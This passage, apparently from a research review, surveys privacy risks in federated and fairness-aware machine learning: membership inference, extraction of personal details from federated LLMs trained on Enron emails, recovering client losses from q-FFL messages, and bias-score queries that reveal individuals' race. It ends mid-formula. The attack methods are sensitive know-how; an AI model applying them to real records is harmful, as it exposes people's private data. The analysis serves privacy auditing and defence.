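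Researchers who can't obtain matching non-members can measure the bias instead. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data and counts only how much more accurate the test is on the real model. For a personalised model, the blind version would need to train on other photographs of the same breeds. The original CLIP wouldn't work as the blind model because it doesn't favour any client's breeds, so the comparison would leave the bias in. If the blind model gave an AUC of 0.568 and the real one 0.579, only the difference of 0.011 would suggest that the model had memorised photographs.

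Prompts can leak information about which records they were trained on. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) tested a language model's prompt with LiRA, a membership inference attack that calibrates for each record. With eight shadow models, the attack reached an AUC of 0.561, or 0.526 when the prompt was trained with noise at ε = 8. The prompt belonged to a single owner, so the result doesn't show how much a federated client's private prompt would leak.

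### Extracting text from federated language models

A model that writes text can reveal its training records more directly, by repeating them. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four clients fine-tune LLaMA language models on emails from the energy company Enron. Training lasted 60 rounds and used each email at most once. The attacker was one of the clients.

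In one attack, the attacker gave the model the first 80% of a training email and let it write the rest. Guo and colleagues scored each completion by its longest sequence of words in common with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model size (parameters) | Average score, all rounds | Completions scoring above 0.95, rounds 51–60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.130 | 1.0% |
| 3 billion | 0.162 | 1.2% |
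| 8 billion | 0.181 | 1.5% |
| 13 billion | 0.191 | 2.0% |

Near-perfect copies were rare, but the copied parts included personal details. A manual check of the best 30% of completions from the 8-billion-parameter model found that it had correctly reproduced 44 of 118 names, phone numbers, email addresses, dates and web links. After three rounds, it had reproduced 14 of 84. The 1-billion-parameter model reproduced 32 of 101 after 60 rounds.

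The attacker can do better by comparing consecutive global models, because a word that has just become more likely may come from text in the latest round. Suppose the new model gives "7" a probability of 0.30 as the next digit of a phone number and "4" a probability of 0.25, while the previous model gave them 0.32 and 0.05. The attack weights each probability by how much it has risen, so "4" now ranks first. This weighting increased leakage by 13.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

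Some of these details may not come from the particular email under attack. The Enron emails are public, so the models may have seen them before fine-tuning, and many contain standard wording, such as automatic order confirmations. However, Guo and colleagues found that the generated text resembled the training data much more after fine-tuning than before. A test on held-back emails would show how much of this resemblance comes from memorising individual messages. But if someone's phone number appears in the output, it makes no difference to them which email the model learned it from.

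The effect of model size is less certain than it appears from the table, because the 13-billion-parameter model belongs to an older LLaMA generation than the others and the two larger models were trained at a lower learning rate. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found no clear trend between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They gave the model only the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a record and used a plagiarism detector to compare its output with the training texts of all three clients.

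On medical questions, 1.45% of the openings led to text resembling the same client's records and 0.81% to text resembling another client's. On conversations between patients and doctors, the rates were almost equal, at 1.53% and 1.45%. Some of these matches are probably ordinary medical language, since one of the "verbatim" matches is little more than a list of common conditions. Federated training did not clearly reduce copying compared with training on pooled data. For the conversations, the overall rate was 3.99% with federated training and 3.42% with pooled data, but for summaries it was 0.43% and 0.56%.

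Neither study personalised its models. Guo and colleagues did test whether training fewer parameters reduces memorisation, by training small added matrices instead of the whole network. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter models copied little, but they also learned little from the emails, while the 13-billion-parameter model soon began copying much more. So training only a small part of a model, as prompt tuning does, doesn't by itself prevent memorisation.

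## Fair training by reweighting clients or by personal models: what was sent and what was tested

Methods that make federated models fairer also change what clients send and how much influence each client has. Some give extra weight to the clients or groups that the model serves badly. Others give each client a personal model, which can suit it even when the shared model does not. Agnostic federated learning, q-FFL, FairFed and Ditto, four influential methods from 2019 to 2021, cover both approaches. Their papers report detailed measurements of fairness and accuracy, but no tests of what an attacker could learn about the people in the data.

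### Training for the worst-off domain

Federated averaging fits the clients that take part in training, who may not resemble the people who end up using the model. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, imagined training data that came mostly from expensive phones, whose owners are often engineers. The model would then suit engineers better than everyone else. Their alternative is to solve

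min over w, max over λ, of Σₖ λₖ · Lₖ(w)

where Lₖ(w) is the model's loss on domain k and the weights λₖ are at least 0 and add up to 1. A domain can be a client, a cluster of clients or a demographic group. Training looks for the parameters w that do best when an imagined opponent picks the weights. The opponent would put all the weight on the domain with the highest loss, so training lowers the loss of whichever domain is worst off. This can't correct data that are themselves biased, such as salaries that reflect discrimination.

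The algorithm alternates between adjusting w to lower the weighted loss and raising λₖ in proportion to Lₖ(w). Whoever updates λₖ therefore needs each domain's loss as well as the usual updates. In *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021), a version for large federations, clients return three quantities along with their model in every round.

If each hospital is a domain, agnostic federated learning requires it to report its loss routinely. The loss is only one number, but an operator could use it to tune Diana and colleagues' active attack.

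One variant of the algorithm would reveal even more if a federation followed it literally, because it saves computing time by estimating a domain's loss from a single randomly drawn record. An operator with a candidate record could compute that record's loss on the same model and compare it with the domain's. If the two losses agreed to many decimal places, the domain would almost certainly contain that record or an identical one. Averaging the loss over a large batch prevents this direct match.

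In one test, Mohri and colleagues predicted who earned more than $50,000 in the Adult census data, treating the 413 people with doctorates as one domain and the other 32,148 people as a second. Ordinary training was right for 69.6% of the people with doctorates and 82.2% of the rest. Agnostic training raised accuracy to 71.5% for people with doctorates but lowered it to 80.2% for the rest. In a clothing test, it raised accuracy on shirts, the hardest of three categories, from 71.2% to 74.5%.

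Mohri and colleagues also derived a limit on how much worse the model can do on new records than on its training records. One term of this limit grows in proportion to √(s/m), where m is the total number of records and s, the skewness, measures how far the weights stray from the domains' shares of the data. If all the weight goes to the people with doctorates, s is 32,561/413, or about 79, and s/m equals 1/413. The guarantee is then no better than for a model trained on those 413 people alone. They proposed a penalty on skewed weights to protect accuracy. Since the penalty also discourages overfitting, it might reduce leakage too.

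They did not examine leakage. Their review of earlier work mentions differential privacy, and their experiments measure how well the models predict.

### Raising the weight of badly served clients

Agnostic federated learning looks only at the worst domain, and its inventors tested it with two or three domains. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, wanted a method that works with many clients and lets engineers choose how much fairness to impose. Their method, q-FFL, minimises

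Σₖ pₖ / (q + 1) · Fₖ(w)^(q+1)

where pₖ is client k's base weight, usually its share of the data, and Fₖ is its loss. The gradient of this expression is

Σₖ pₖ · Fₖ(w)^q · ∇Fₖ(w)

so client k's gradient has a weight of pₖ · Fₖ^q. With q = 0 this is ordinary federated learning, and a very large q gives agnostic federated learning. With q = 2, a client with a loss of 1.0 has a factor of 1, and a client with a loss of 0.2 has a factor of 0.04. If their base weights are equal, the first client counts 25 times as much as the second.

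A round works like this:

1. The server sends the model w to the selected clients.
2. Each client computes its loss Fₖ on w, then trains w on its own data to get w̄ₖ.
3. The client computes dₖ = L · (w − w̄ₖ), where L is a constant that everyone knows.
4. The client sends Δₖ = Fₖ^q · dₖ and a second quantity, hₖ = q · Fₖ^(q−1) · ‖dₖ‖² + L · Fₖ^q, which controls the size of the server's step.
5. The server adds up both quantities over the clients and subtracts ΣΔₖ / Σhₖ from w.

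Clients don't send their loss, but the server's operator can work it out. Since dₖ = Δₖ / Fₖ^q, the second quantity is

hₖ = q · ‖Δₖ‖² / Fₖ^(q+1) + L · Fₖ^q

and the loss is the only unknown. With q = 1, L = 10, ‖Δₖ‖² = 1 and hₖ = 9, for example, the only possible losses are 0.50 and about 0.69. There are never more than two solutions, because the right-hand side first falls and then rises as the loss grows. Dividing Δₖ by Fₖ^q then gives the client's ordinary update. An operator who sees individual messages therefore learns about as much as under federated averaging, and can also narrow the client's loss down to one or two values.

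Secure aggregation would prevent this, because the server uses only the two sums. It fits agnostic federated learning less well, since each domain's weight depends on that domain's own loss, and would help only if each domain contained many clients. Li and colleagues do not discuss privacy or test any attack.

Across four datasets, q-FFL reduced the variance of accuracy between clients by 45% on average, while average accuracy barely changed. The largest gain came on vehicle sensor data, where accuracy rose from 43.0% to 69.9% for the worst-served tenth of clients and fell from 95.7% to 94.0% for the best-served tenth. On the Adult data, q-FFL reached 74.4% accuracy for people with doctorates, compared with 73.0% in the researchers' own run of agnostic federated learning.

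### What extra weight could mean for a client's privacy

Li and colleagues ran no attack, so the effect of a 25-fold weight on privacy leakage can only be inferred, and there are reasons to expect either an increase or a decrease.

The first concern is leakage to other clients, who see only the combined model. Suppose ten clients have equal base weights and gradients of similar size. One has a loss of 1.0, the others have a loss of 0.2, and q is 2. The high-loss client contributes 1/(1 + 9 × 0.2²), or 74%, of the combined update, compared with 10% under federated averaging. Anyone who compares two consecutive global models sees mostly that client's update. Secure aggregation doesn't help, because the leak comes from the sum itself.

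The client's extra weight also applies to each of its records. Base weights are usually proportional to the number of records, so each of this client's records counts 25 times as much as a record at another client. As with small clusters, the model should therefore fit individual records more closely.

However, the weight shrinks as the model improves. In this example, the client's share of the update is 31% once its loss has fallen to 0.4. Li and colleagues found some evidence that this matters for overfitting when they compared q-FFL with a simpler method that gives every client the same weight throughout. Equal weighting tended to produce more even accuracy on the training data, but less even accuracy on new data. They suspected that a fixed weight lets the model overfit clients with very few records, whereas q-FFL reduces a client's weight once its loss is small.

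A high loss also means that the model doesn't yet fit the client's records, so a simple attack that looks for low losses would miss them. The riskiest case is probably a client whose loss stays high because its data are noisy or unusual. Such a client keeps its extra weight, and the model can reduce the client's loss only by memorising its records.

Experiments in *Ditto* show how strongly such clients can influence a reweighted model. When a fifth of the devices were given wrong labels for clothing pictures, accuracy on the other devices fell from 91.1% to 89.7% with ordinary training, but from 90.9% to 75.1% with TERM, a successor to q-FFL. Testing whether this influence leads to leakage would require a membership attack on each client at several values of q.

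### Measuring group bias through sums

*FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) addresses group fairness, measured mainly by the equal opportunity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of positive cases that the model gets right. Each client first corrects for bias in its own training, for example by reweighting its records. This often isn't enough when clients' data differ, since a client with few men has little information about how the model treats men elsewhere.

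FairFed therefore also adjusts how much each client counts. If G is the gap over everyone's data and Gₖ is the gap at client k, then

gₖ = |G − Gₖ|

ωₖ ← ωₖ − β · (gₖ − average of all gₖ)

where ωₖ is the client's weight and β sets how fast the weights change. A client whose local gap is close to the overall gap gains weight, and a client whose gap is far from it loses weight.

One test of FairFed used three groups of hospital staff as clients, with 707 records from day-shift nurses, 609 from night-shift nurses and 244 from nursing assistants. Their starting weights are 0.45, 0.39 and 0.16. If their values of gₖ were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.12 (invented figures), one round with β = 1 would change the weights to 0.49, 0.41 and 0.10. The nursing assistants, who differ most from the rest, lose influence. q-FFL tends to give unusual clients more weight. If extra weight increases exposure, FairFed may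 reduce these clients' exposure, but it could also leave them with a model that suits them less well.

Ezzeldin and colleagues designed the messages with privacy in mind. Secure aggregation supplies every total that the server needs:

- before training, the share of all records that are positive cases in each group;
- in every round, the overall gap G and the overall accuracy;
- the average of the gₖ;
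- the weighted sum of the client updates, and the sum of the weights.

Each client computes its own weight, and the server never receives any individual client's separate results for women or men. Several rival methods do require those results, and Ezzeldin and colleagues warn that sending them could leak information about the clients' data. They did not run an attack to test for leaks in either those methods or their own.

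FairFed's fairness gains vary a lot. On the Adult data, with men and women spread very unevenly across clients, it cut the gap in equal opportunity to 1.7 points, from 17.4 under federated averaging. A rival method, FedFB, reached 1.9 points, so FairFed's main advantage in this test is that clients disclose less. On census data split by state, the gap between white and non-white people fell only from 6.2 to 5.0 points.

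For the hospital staff, the gap between women and men fell from 19.9 points to 0.4. But that model, which predicted whether someone was more stressed than usual, was right only 55.6% of the time. Always answering "no" would be right for about 53% of the records, so the model was fair mostly in that it was nearly useless for both groups.

### How a bias score reveals one person's group

Secure aggregation hides each client's contribution to G but delivers G exactly, and an exact bias score can reveal individuals' protected attributes. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) showed this for lenders in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* A lender may not use race in credit decisions, yet it must prove that its decisions don't discriminate. Many institutions therefore separate the model's developers, who never see applicants' race, from a compliance team that does. The developers send the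 team a model and get back its bias score. For demographic parity, this score is the model's acceptance rate for the advantaged group minus its acceptance rate for the disadvantaged group.

Suppose the test data contain 80 people from the advantaged group and 20 from the other, and the developers submit a model that accepts only one person. The score is 1/80 = +0.0125 if that person is in the advantaged group and −1/20 = −0.05 otherwise. One query reveals the person's race and the size of both groups.

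The compliance team might notice such an odd model, so the developers can instead submit two ordinary models that differ only in their decision about one applicant. The scores then differ by 1/80 or 1/20, and the sign of the difference again shows the applicant's group.

Learning everyone's race this way takes about one query per person, but Hamman and colleagues needed far fewer when one group was small. Each score gives the developers a linear equation whose unknowns are people's groups. When one group is small, compressed sensing can solve for them even with fewer equations than people. The number of queries then grows roughly with N₀ · log(n/N₀), where n is the number of people and N₀ is the size of the smaller group.

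They tested this on the Adult data with race as the secret attribute and about 10% of people in the smaller group. They trained one model and made versions of it by shifting each predicted probability by a random amount of up to 0.1. The versions averaged about 86% accuracy, so none would look suspicious. With 100 people, 40 queries recovered everyone's race, while 25 queries gave a balanced accuracy of 63%, where 50% is chance. With 1,000 people, 400 queries recovered everyone's race.

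The proposed remedy is to add random noise to each score, in an amount that depends on how much one person's race can change the score. In a dataset with 90 people in one group and 10 in the other, the change is at most about 0.11. In the worst possible dataset of 100 people, with only two in the smaller group, it is about 0.51. Noise based on the worst case would obscure the score, but noise based on the real dataset could help reveal how small the smaller group is. Hamman and colleagues use a compromise called smooth sensitivity, which also considers similar datasets and gives less weight to those further from the real one.

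For 40 queries about 100 people at a privacy budget of ε = 10, the reported average error is 0.012, compared with 0.237 for worst-case noise, and the attack did no better than chance. These errors don't match the paper's formula. With about ten people in the smaller group, the formula requires enough noise that half of the answers would be wrong by more than 8, although a true score always lies between −1 and 1. Even at ε = 100, half would be wrong by more than 0.27, while the reported average error is 0.0007. The experiments probably used less noise than the guarantee requires, so they don't show that 40 useful answers are possible at these budgets. Answering fewer queries would require less noise.

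The setting was not federated, but FairFed's rounds resemble a series of bias queries. In every round, the server sends out a model and receives the overall gap. An operator who already had everyone's other data, as Diana and colleagues' attacker did, could choose the models and solve for the sensitive attribute. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the attack needs only the total. But the equal opportunity gap reveals information only about people with a positive outcome, and an operator who follows the protocol gets a sequence of similar models, whose scores reveal less than those of Hamman and colleagues' random variations would.

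Methods in which each client reports its own results by group should be easier to attack, since a client has data on fewer people than the whole federation. In Hamman and colleagues' tests, an attack on 100 people took a tenth as many queries as an attack on 1,000.

### Fairness through personal models

Ditto, which three of the four q-FFL researchers helped to develop, leaves the weights alone. Each client trains two models. It trains a copy of the global model w and uploads the change, as in federated averaging. It also keeps a personal model vₖ, which the penalty (λ/2) · ‖vₖ − w‖² ties to w. Its training steps are

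vₖ ← vₖ − η · (∇Fₖ(vₖ) + λ · (vₖ − w))

where η is the learning rate. The first term in the brackets pulls the personal model towards the client's own data and the second pulls it towards the global model.

In Ditto, the server receives the same messages as in federated averaging, because the client trains its copy of w without using vₖ. This avoids the dependence that London's attack relies on, and the Ditto paper mentions his result as a concern about other personalised methods. But the same uploads leak the same information, so Diana and colleagues' attacks should work unchanged on Ditto.

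The new risk lies in the personal model. Suppose there is only one parameter, the client's loss is ½ · (v − 2.2)², and the global model is at 1.0. The optimal local model is then at 2.2, and the best personal model is (2.2 + λ · 1.0) / (1 + λ):

| λ | Personal model | Share of the distance to the optimal local model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.60 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2.09 | 91% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 100% |

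In the experiments, devices chose from the first three values when they weren't facing a strong attack. A small λ gives almost the optimal local model. The server never sees this model, but anyone who can query it might be able to run a membership attack. This risk matters more for a hospital that offers its model to other doctors than for a phone that only its owner uses.

The researchers analysed a simple case with no malicious devices and found that the best value is λ = σ² / (n · τ²), where σ² is the noise in a client's records, n is the number of records and τ² measures how much clients differ. With σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1, the best λ is 1 for a client with 10 records and 0.1 for a client with 100. Choosing λ for accuracy therefore ties small clients more tightly to the global model, which should protect them somewhat. When clients differ more, the best λ is smaller for every client. In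 the main experiments, each device picked the λ that gave the best accuracy on its held-back records, without regard to privacy.

On handwritten characters from 205 writers, Ditto averaged 83.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9 points between devices. Federated averaging scored 80.4%, with a standard deviation of 11 points, and models that devices trained alone scored 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Across all datasets, Ditto was about 5 points more accurate than TERM and had about 10% less variance between devices.

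The paper tests attacks that damage the model but don't extract anything from it. Malicious devices trained on wrong labels, sent random updates or sent hugely magnified ones, and the researchers measured how well the model still worked for everyone else. They expect Ditto to lose less accuracy than a global model under differential privacy, and they name privacy as a topic for future work.

### The four methods side by side

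| | Agnostic federated learning | q-FFL | FairFed | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair to whom | The worst-off domain | All clients | Demographic groups | All clients |
| How it works | Minimises the highest domain loss | Gives client k a weight of pₖ · Fₖ^q | Favours clients whose bias is close to the overall bias | Gives each client a personal model tied to a global one |
| What the server needs | Updates and each domain's loss | Sums of two quantities, which clients send individually | Sums only, including the overall bias | The same updates as in federated averaging |
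| Fairness result | Accuracy for people with doctorates up from 69.6% to 71.5% | Variance between clients down 45% on average | Adult gap down from 17.4 to 1.7 points | Variance about 10% lower than with TERM |
| Privacy discussion | A mention of earlier work | None | Secure aggregation, and a warning about rival methods | Same exposure as the global method, with more left to future work |
| Attacks run | None | None | None | Three poisoning attacks, no inference attack |

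### Why the privacy tests are missing

None of the four teams explains why it ran no inference attack, so any explanation has to be based on their papers and the data they used.

Some researchers may have thought that keeping data on the device was enough protection. Ezzeldin and colleagues describe federated learning as training "without requiring direct access to clients' data, hence maintaining their privacy". This can't be the whole explanation, since they also warn that group statistics may leak. The original federated averaging paper had already noted that updates can leak.

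FairFed's reliance on secure aggregation partly explains why it didn't test for privacy leakage, although the sums and the finished model can still be attacked. The other three papers' methods don't depend on secure aggregation, so it doesn't explain the missing tests there.

Chen and colleagues found that most studies of federated learning deal with either fairness or privacy, but not both. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), for example, defines trustworthiness in terms of security, robustness and privacy, and leaves out fairness. However, *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) lists several methods that combine fairness with differential privacy. Ezzeldin and colleagues compared FairFed with a competing method designed to add noise to the group statistics it collects, but they turned the noise off so that they could test that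 method at its fairest.

The choice of data may also have played a part. Li and colleagues used vehicle sensors, tweets and Shakespeare's plays, and the Ditto experiments used handwriting, clothing, celebrities' faces and questions from a programming site. Revealing that a line of Shakespeare was in the training data would harm nobody. But a membership attack can give a useful measurement without sensitive data, as Jung and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits show. Three of the four papers also used the Adult data, which contain gender, race and income, so those teams could have tried attribute inference without collecting anything new.

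The separation between fields seems the strongest of these explanations. Ditto shared code for its experiments, simulated malicious devices and cited London's privacy result, so it had most of what an inference attack needed. It set out to study fairness together with robustness, so the attacks it ran tested robustness.

### Fairness papers since 2025

*FedPCD* (2026) divides current client-fairness methods into those that reweight clients, those that resolve conflicts between clients' updates, and those that optimise fairness together with other goals. To resolve a conflict between two updates, the server normally has to compare them, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. In *Geometric Fairness-Aware Routing for Federated Edge Networks* (2026), a client's weight is proportional to (1 − ρ) · n, where n is its number of records and ρ is an inequality score between 0 and 1. An operator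 who knows n and the weights can work out which clients have the most unequal results.

*Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) addresses a weakness of methods like q-FFL. A client's loss may be high because its data are hard to predict, and forcing all clients to the same loss can make things worse for those that were doing well. Its method, EAGLE, compares how far each client's loss is from the lowest it could reach. If one client has a loss of 1.0 and could reach 0.8, while another has 0.5 and could reach 0.1, the model serves the second client worse, because its gap is 0.4 rather than 0.2.

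This should keep a client with noisy data from holding a large weight forever, which might also reduce memorisation. But the method needs an estimate of each client's lowest possible loss, which is the loss of its optimal local model. An operator trying to recover that model could use this estimate to tell when the recovery is complete. The limitations the researchers list include unreliable estimates, client dropout and difficult tuning, but not leakage.

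Like Ditto, *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) tests fairness when some clients could spoil the model. With 60% of clients unreliable, its method cut the demographic parity gap on one dataset from 13.9 to 4.4 points, while accuracy fell by about one point.

Some researchers have begun to study fairness and privacy attacks together, as RESFL's developers did with their attribute probes. *FinP* (2025) treats unequal privacy risk as a fairness problem, and *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) examines the question in its title for binary classifiers. Privacy researchers also cite the older fairness work, as Jung and colleagues do with FairFed in their study of attacks on clustered models.

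## Does enforcing group fairness make membership easier to infer?

Two studies conflict on whether making a classifier fairer makes membership easier to infer. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that it does for the people whom the ordinary model serves worst. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, found that fair models resist the usual attacks better than biased ones. Both studies used ordinary classifiers trained on pooled data, so neither is direct evidence about federated models.

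### Forcing a close fit to a few records

Chang and Shokri mainly studied equalised odds. They required

|error(g, y) − error(g′, y)| ≤ c

for every pair of groups g and g′ and each outcome y, where error(g, y) is the share of people in group g with outcome y that the model gets wrong. In the strictest version c was 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point. The model has to meet this limit on its training data, and nothing forces it to do so on new records. The training procedure fits the classifier repeatedly, changing the cost of particular mistakes each time, and the finished model chooses at random among the versions.

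The attack classifies records with a low loss as members. Chang and Shokri set a separate loss threshold for each subgroup (a demographic group combined with a true outcome), because a loss that is normal in one subgroup can be suspiciously low in another. They picked the thresholds knowing which records were members, so their figures approximate the strongest attack of this type. A real attacker would have to estimate the thresholds.

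They first used 2,500 artificial records with two features each. A fifth of the records belonged to the smaller group, and only a tenth of those had the negative outcome, so the smallest subgroup had about 50 records, half of them in the training data. These are the results for a small neural network, before and after Chang and Shokri imposed the constraint:

| Subgroup | Share of records | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack accuracy |
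|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group, negative | 2% | 47.8% → 81.2% | 41.6% → 53.8% | 60.7% → 68.3% |
| Smaller group, positive | 18% | 85.8% → 86.6% | 85.1% → 83.8% | 52.9% → 54.2% |
| Larger group, negative | 40% | 85.1% → 81.3% | 84.6% → 80.9% | 52.1% → 51.9% |
| Larger group, positive | 40% | 89.2% → 86.8% | 89.0% → 86.4% | 52.2% → 52.1% |

For the smallest subgroup, accuracy rose by 33 points on training records but only 12 on new ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from memorising about 25 records. Chang and Shokri also measured memorisation directly, by comparing the model's loss on a record with and without that record in the training data. In the smallest subgroup, this difference was about twice as large for the fair model. The attack's accuracy on one record rose from 63% to 93%.

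Results under different fairness measures support this explanation. Equal opportunity ignores negative cases, so it does not push the model to fit the smallest subgroup better, and attack accuracy on that subgroup stayed at 60.5%. A constraint on false alarms alone, which applies to that subgroup, raised attack accuracy there to 67.9%.

Enforcing fairness can also lower the risk if it doesn't make the model fit anyone better. In a separate run, post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's decisions without changing the model, cut attack accuracy on the smallest subgroup from 63.9% to 55%. It equalised the error rates mainly by making the larger group worse off, as the share of that group's negative cases classified correctly fell from 85.6% to 48.4%.

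Chang and Shokri then trained decision trees on a bank's marketing records, on records of law students, and on COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants used to predict reoffending. Membership in COMPAS is sensitive because the people in it have a criminal history. Across five combinations of dataset and protected attribute, enforcing fairness raised attack accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points on the subgroup that the plain model served worst.

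The largest rise came from the law students, split by race. The worst-served subgroup there was white students with the unfavourable outcome, who made up 2.7% of the records. Under the constraint, accuracy on the subgroup's training records rose from 43.4% to 54.3%, while accuracy on new records rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. Attack accuracy rose from 71.1% to 81.8%. So enforcing fairness can expose people who aren't in a demographic minority, in this case white students with a rare outcome. The rise in attack accuracy also depended on the depth of the tree. A shallow tree, with at most five questions in a row, couldn't fit these students closely, and attack accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 58.3%. With up to fifteen questions, it rose from 87.4% to 95.5%.

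Some of this rise may come from the training procedure instead of the fairness constraint. When Chang and Shokri split the same students by gender, the plain tree had a gap of 3.5 points, well inside a loose limit of 10 points. The fair procedure with that limit should have changed little, but it raised training accuracy from 95.9% to 97.6% and widened the gap to 9.7 points. Mixing several trees probably fits the training data more closely than one tree does, whatever the constraint. But the constraint also has an effect, because tightening the limit for the students split by race, with the procedure unchanged, raised attack accuracy on the worst-served subgroup from 77.7% to 81.8%.

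### Fair image classifiers that resist attack

Tian and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise smiles in CelebA's celebrity photographs, using training data in which one gender outnumbered the other nine to one. They then trained a fair version by blending examples from different groups. The gap in equalised odds fell from 21.7 to 5.6 points, and accuracy on new photographs rose from 87.6% to 90.5%. Both membership inference attacks were less successful on the fair model. The accuracy of a shadow-model attack fell from 59.8% to 53.2%, and the share of members that LiRA identified at a false alarm rate of 0.1% fell from 0.6% to 0.2%.

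Four other approaches to fairness, including reweighting and explicit constraints, also lowered the accuracy of the shadow-model attack. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the fair models' lower confidence about most of their training photographs, which made the scores for those photographs look more like the scores for new ones.

Tian and colleagues found the attack too weak to show that the fair models were safe. A classifier for ten digits returns ten scores, which give an attack model a pattern to learn. A classifier with two answers returns two scores that add up to 1, so the second adds no information and the attack model can only choose a cut-off on the first. A lower cut-off catches more members but also flags more non-members, and Tian and colleagues saw this trade-off across more than 100 attacks. At very low false alarm rates, most of the attacks identified almost no members.

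This argument explains the weakness of the shadow-model attack better than it explains the result with LiRA, which is calibrated separately for each record. LiRA was also less successful against the fair model, so part of the protection is probably real.

### Comparing a biased model with its fair replacement

Tian and colleagues then built an attack that queries both the biased model and the fair one that replaced it, and compares their scores. For example, the fair model might give two photographs the same confidence of 0.80, while the biased model gave the first 0.95 and the second 0.81. If the attacker's shadow models show that enforcing fairness usually lowers confidence on training photographs but not on others, the first photograph is more likely to be a member. A version built on LiRA uses the joint distribution of the two scores.

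An attacker could obtain both sets of scores by querying a public service over several months while its owner corrects it. Tian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could even report the bias to force a correction. The table gives the accuracy of the attack on three collections of face photographs, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and the share of members that the LiRA version identified at a false alarm rate of 0.1%:

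| Dataset | Accuracy: biased model only | Fair model only | Both | Members found: biased model only | Fair model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| UTKFace | 58.5% | 52.6% | 60.2% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| FairFace | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

The attack with both models is much more accurate than an attack on the fair model alone, but only 0.8 to 1.7 points more accurate than an attack on the biased model alone, which anyone with both models could also run. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, the 2025 extension of the study, also tested training data skewed three to one instead of nine to one. In that test, the attack with both models was slightly less accurate than the attack on the biased model, at 58.3% against 58.7%. The gain was larger with a bigger network, ResNet18, where using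 both models raised accuracy from 59.6% to 64.5%.

The benefit is clearer at low false alarm rates, where the second model roughly doubles the number of members found. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an attacker who uses both CelebA models would be right about 92% of the people flagged, compared with 86% for the biased model alone. A useful control would be two biased models trained separately on the same photographs. It would show how much of the gain comes from the fairness correction and how much from having any second model trained on the same people.

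Having the second model helps the attacker much more with attribute inference. On CelebA, the attack inferred a person's gender with 56.5% accuracy from the biased model's scores, 47.5% from the fair model's scores, which is no better than chance, and 75.2% from both. Fairness training changes the scores of men and women differently, so the size and direction of the change reveal the person's gender. The harm is small for photographs, since an attacker who can submit a picture can usually see the person's gender. It could be greater for tabular records that are missing the sensitive column.

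To defend against the attack, Tian and colleagues propose that a service return its answer without a confidence score, round the scores, or never release the biased version. Each option has a drawback, since doctors may need the scores and companies often keep old versions for audits. They also trained with differential privacy at a privacy budget of ε = 0.85, which lowered the accuracy of the attack that uses both models from 60.6% to 53.4%. If both versions are trained on the same people, each with that budget, the budgets add up to a combined guarantee of about ε = 1.7.

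### How both results can hold

Tian and colleagues reported attack results for all photographs together, while Chang and Shokri reported them for each subgroup. If we weight the changes in Chang and Shokri's first table by subgroup size, average attack accuracy rises by only about 0.3 points, although it rises by 7.6 points for the smallest subgroup.

The other difference is whether the fair model generalised better. On CelebA, its accuracy on new photographs rose by three points, and better generalisation makes membership harder to infer. For the law students, accuracy on new records in the worst-served subgroup barely changed, so almost all the extra accuracy on training records came from memorisation.

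Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested five fairness methods on six real tabular datasets and an artificial one, with three membership attacks. They found no consistent effect on membership risk. The method Chang and Shokri used in 2020 generally lowered the risk for random forests but did poorly on single decision trees and neural networks, the two kinds of model in their study. Post-processing brought attacks close to chance but lowered accuracy unpredictably for some subgroups. All the methods kept overall accuracy within about three points, but accuracy for individual subgroups moved by up to 33 points. The smallest subgroups remained the most exposed throughout.

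Suleymanov and colleagues explain the effect of size by estimating how much a model's score for record i changes when that record leaves the training data:

Δᵢ ≈ (1/n_g) · ∇s(xᵢ)ᵀ · H_g⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(zᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of records in the group, ∇ℓ is the record's pull on the parameters, H_g describes how firmly the group's records hold the parameters in place, and ∇s is how strongly the score reacts to the parameters. The formula assumes that a group's own records determine the part of the model that matters for that group. Under that assumption, halving the group doubles the change. (Tobaben and colleagues' slower 1/√S rule also accounts for the random variation that hides the change from an attacker.)

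When groups share parameters, the larger group also holds them in place and dilutes each small-group record. Suppose a model has a single parameter, which is the weighted average of 25 small-group records with weight w and 1,225 other records with weight 1. One small-group record then determines a share

w / (25w + 1,225)

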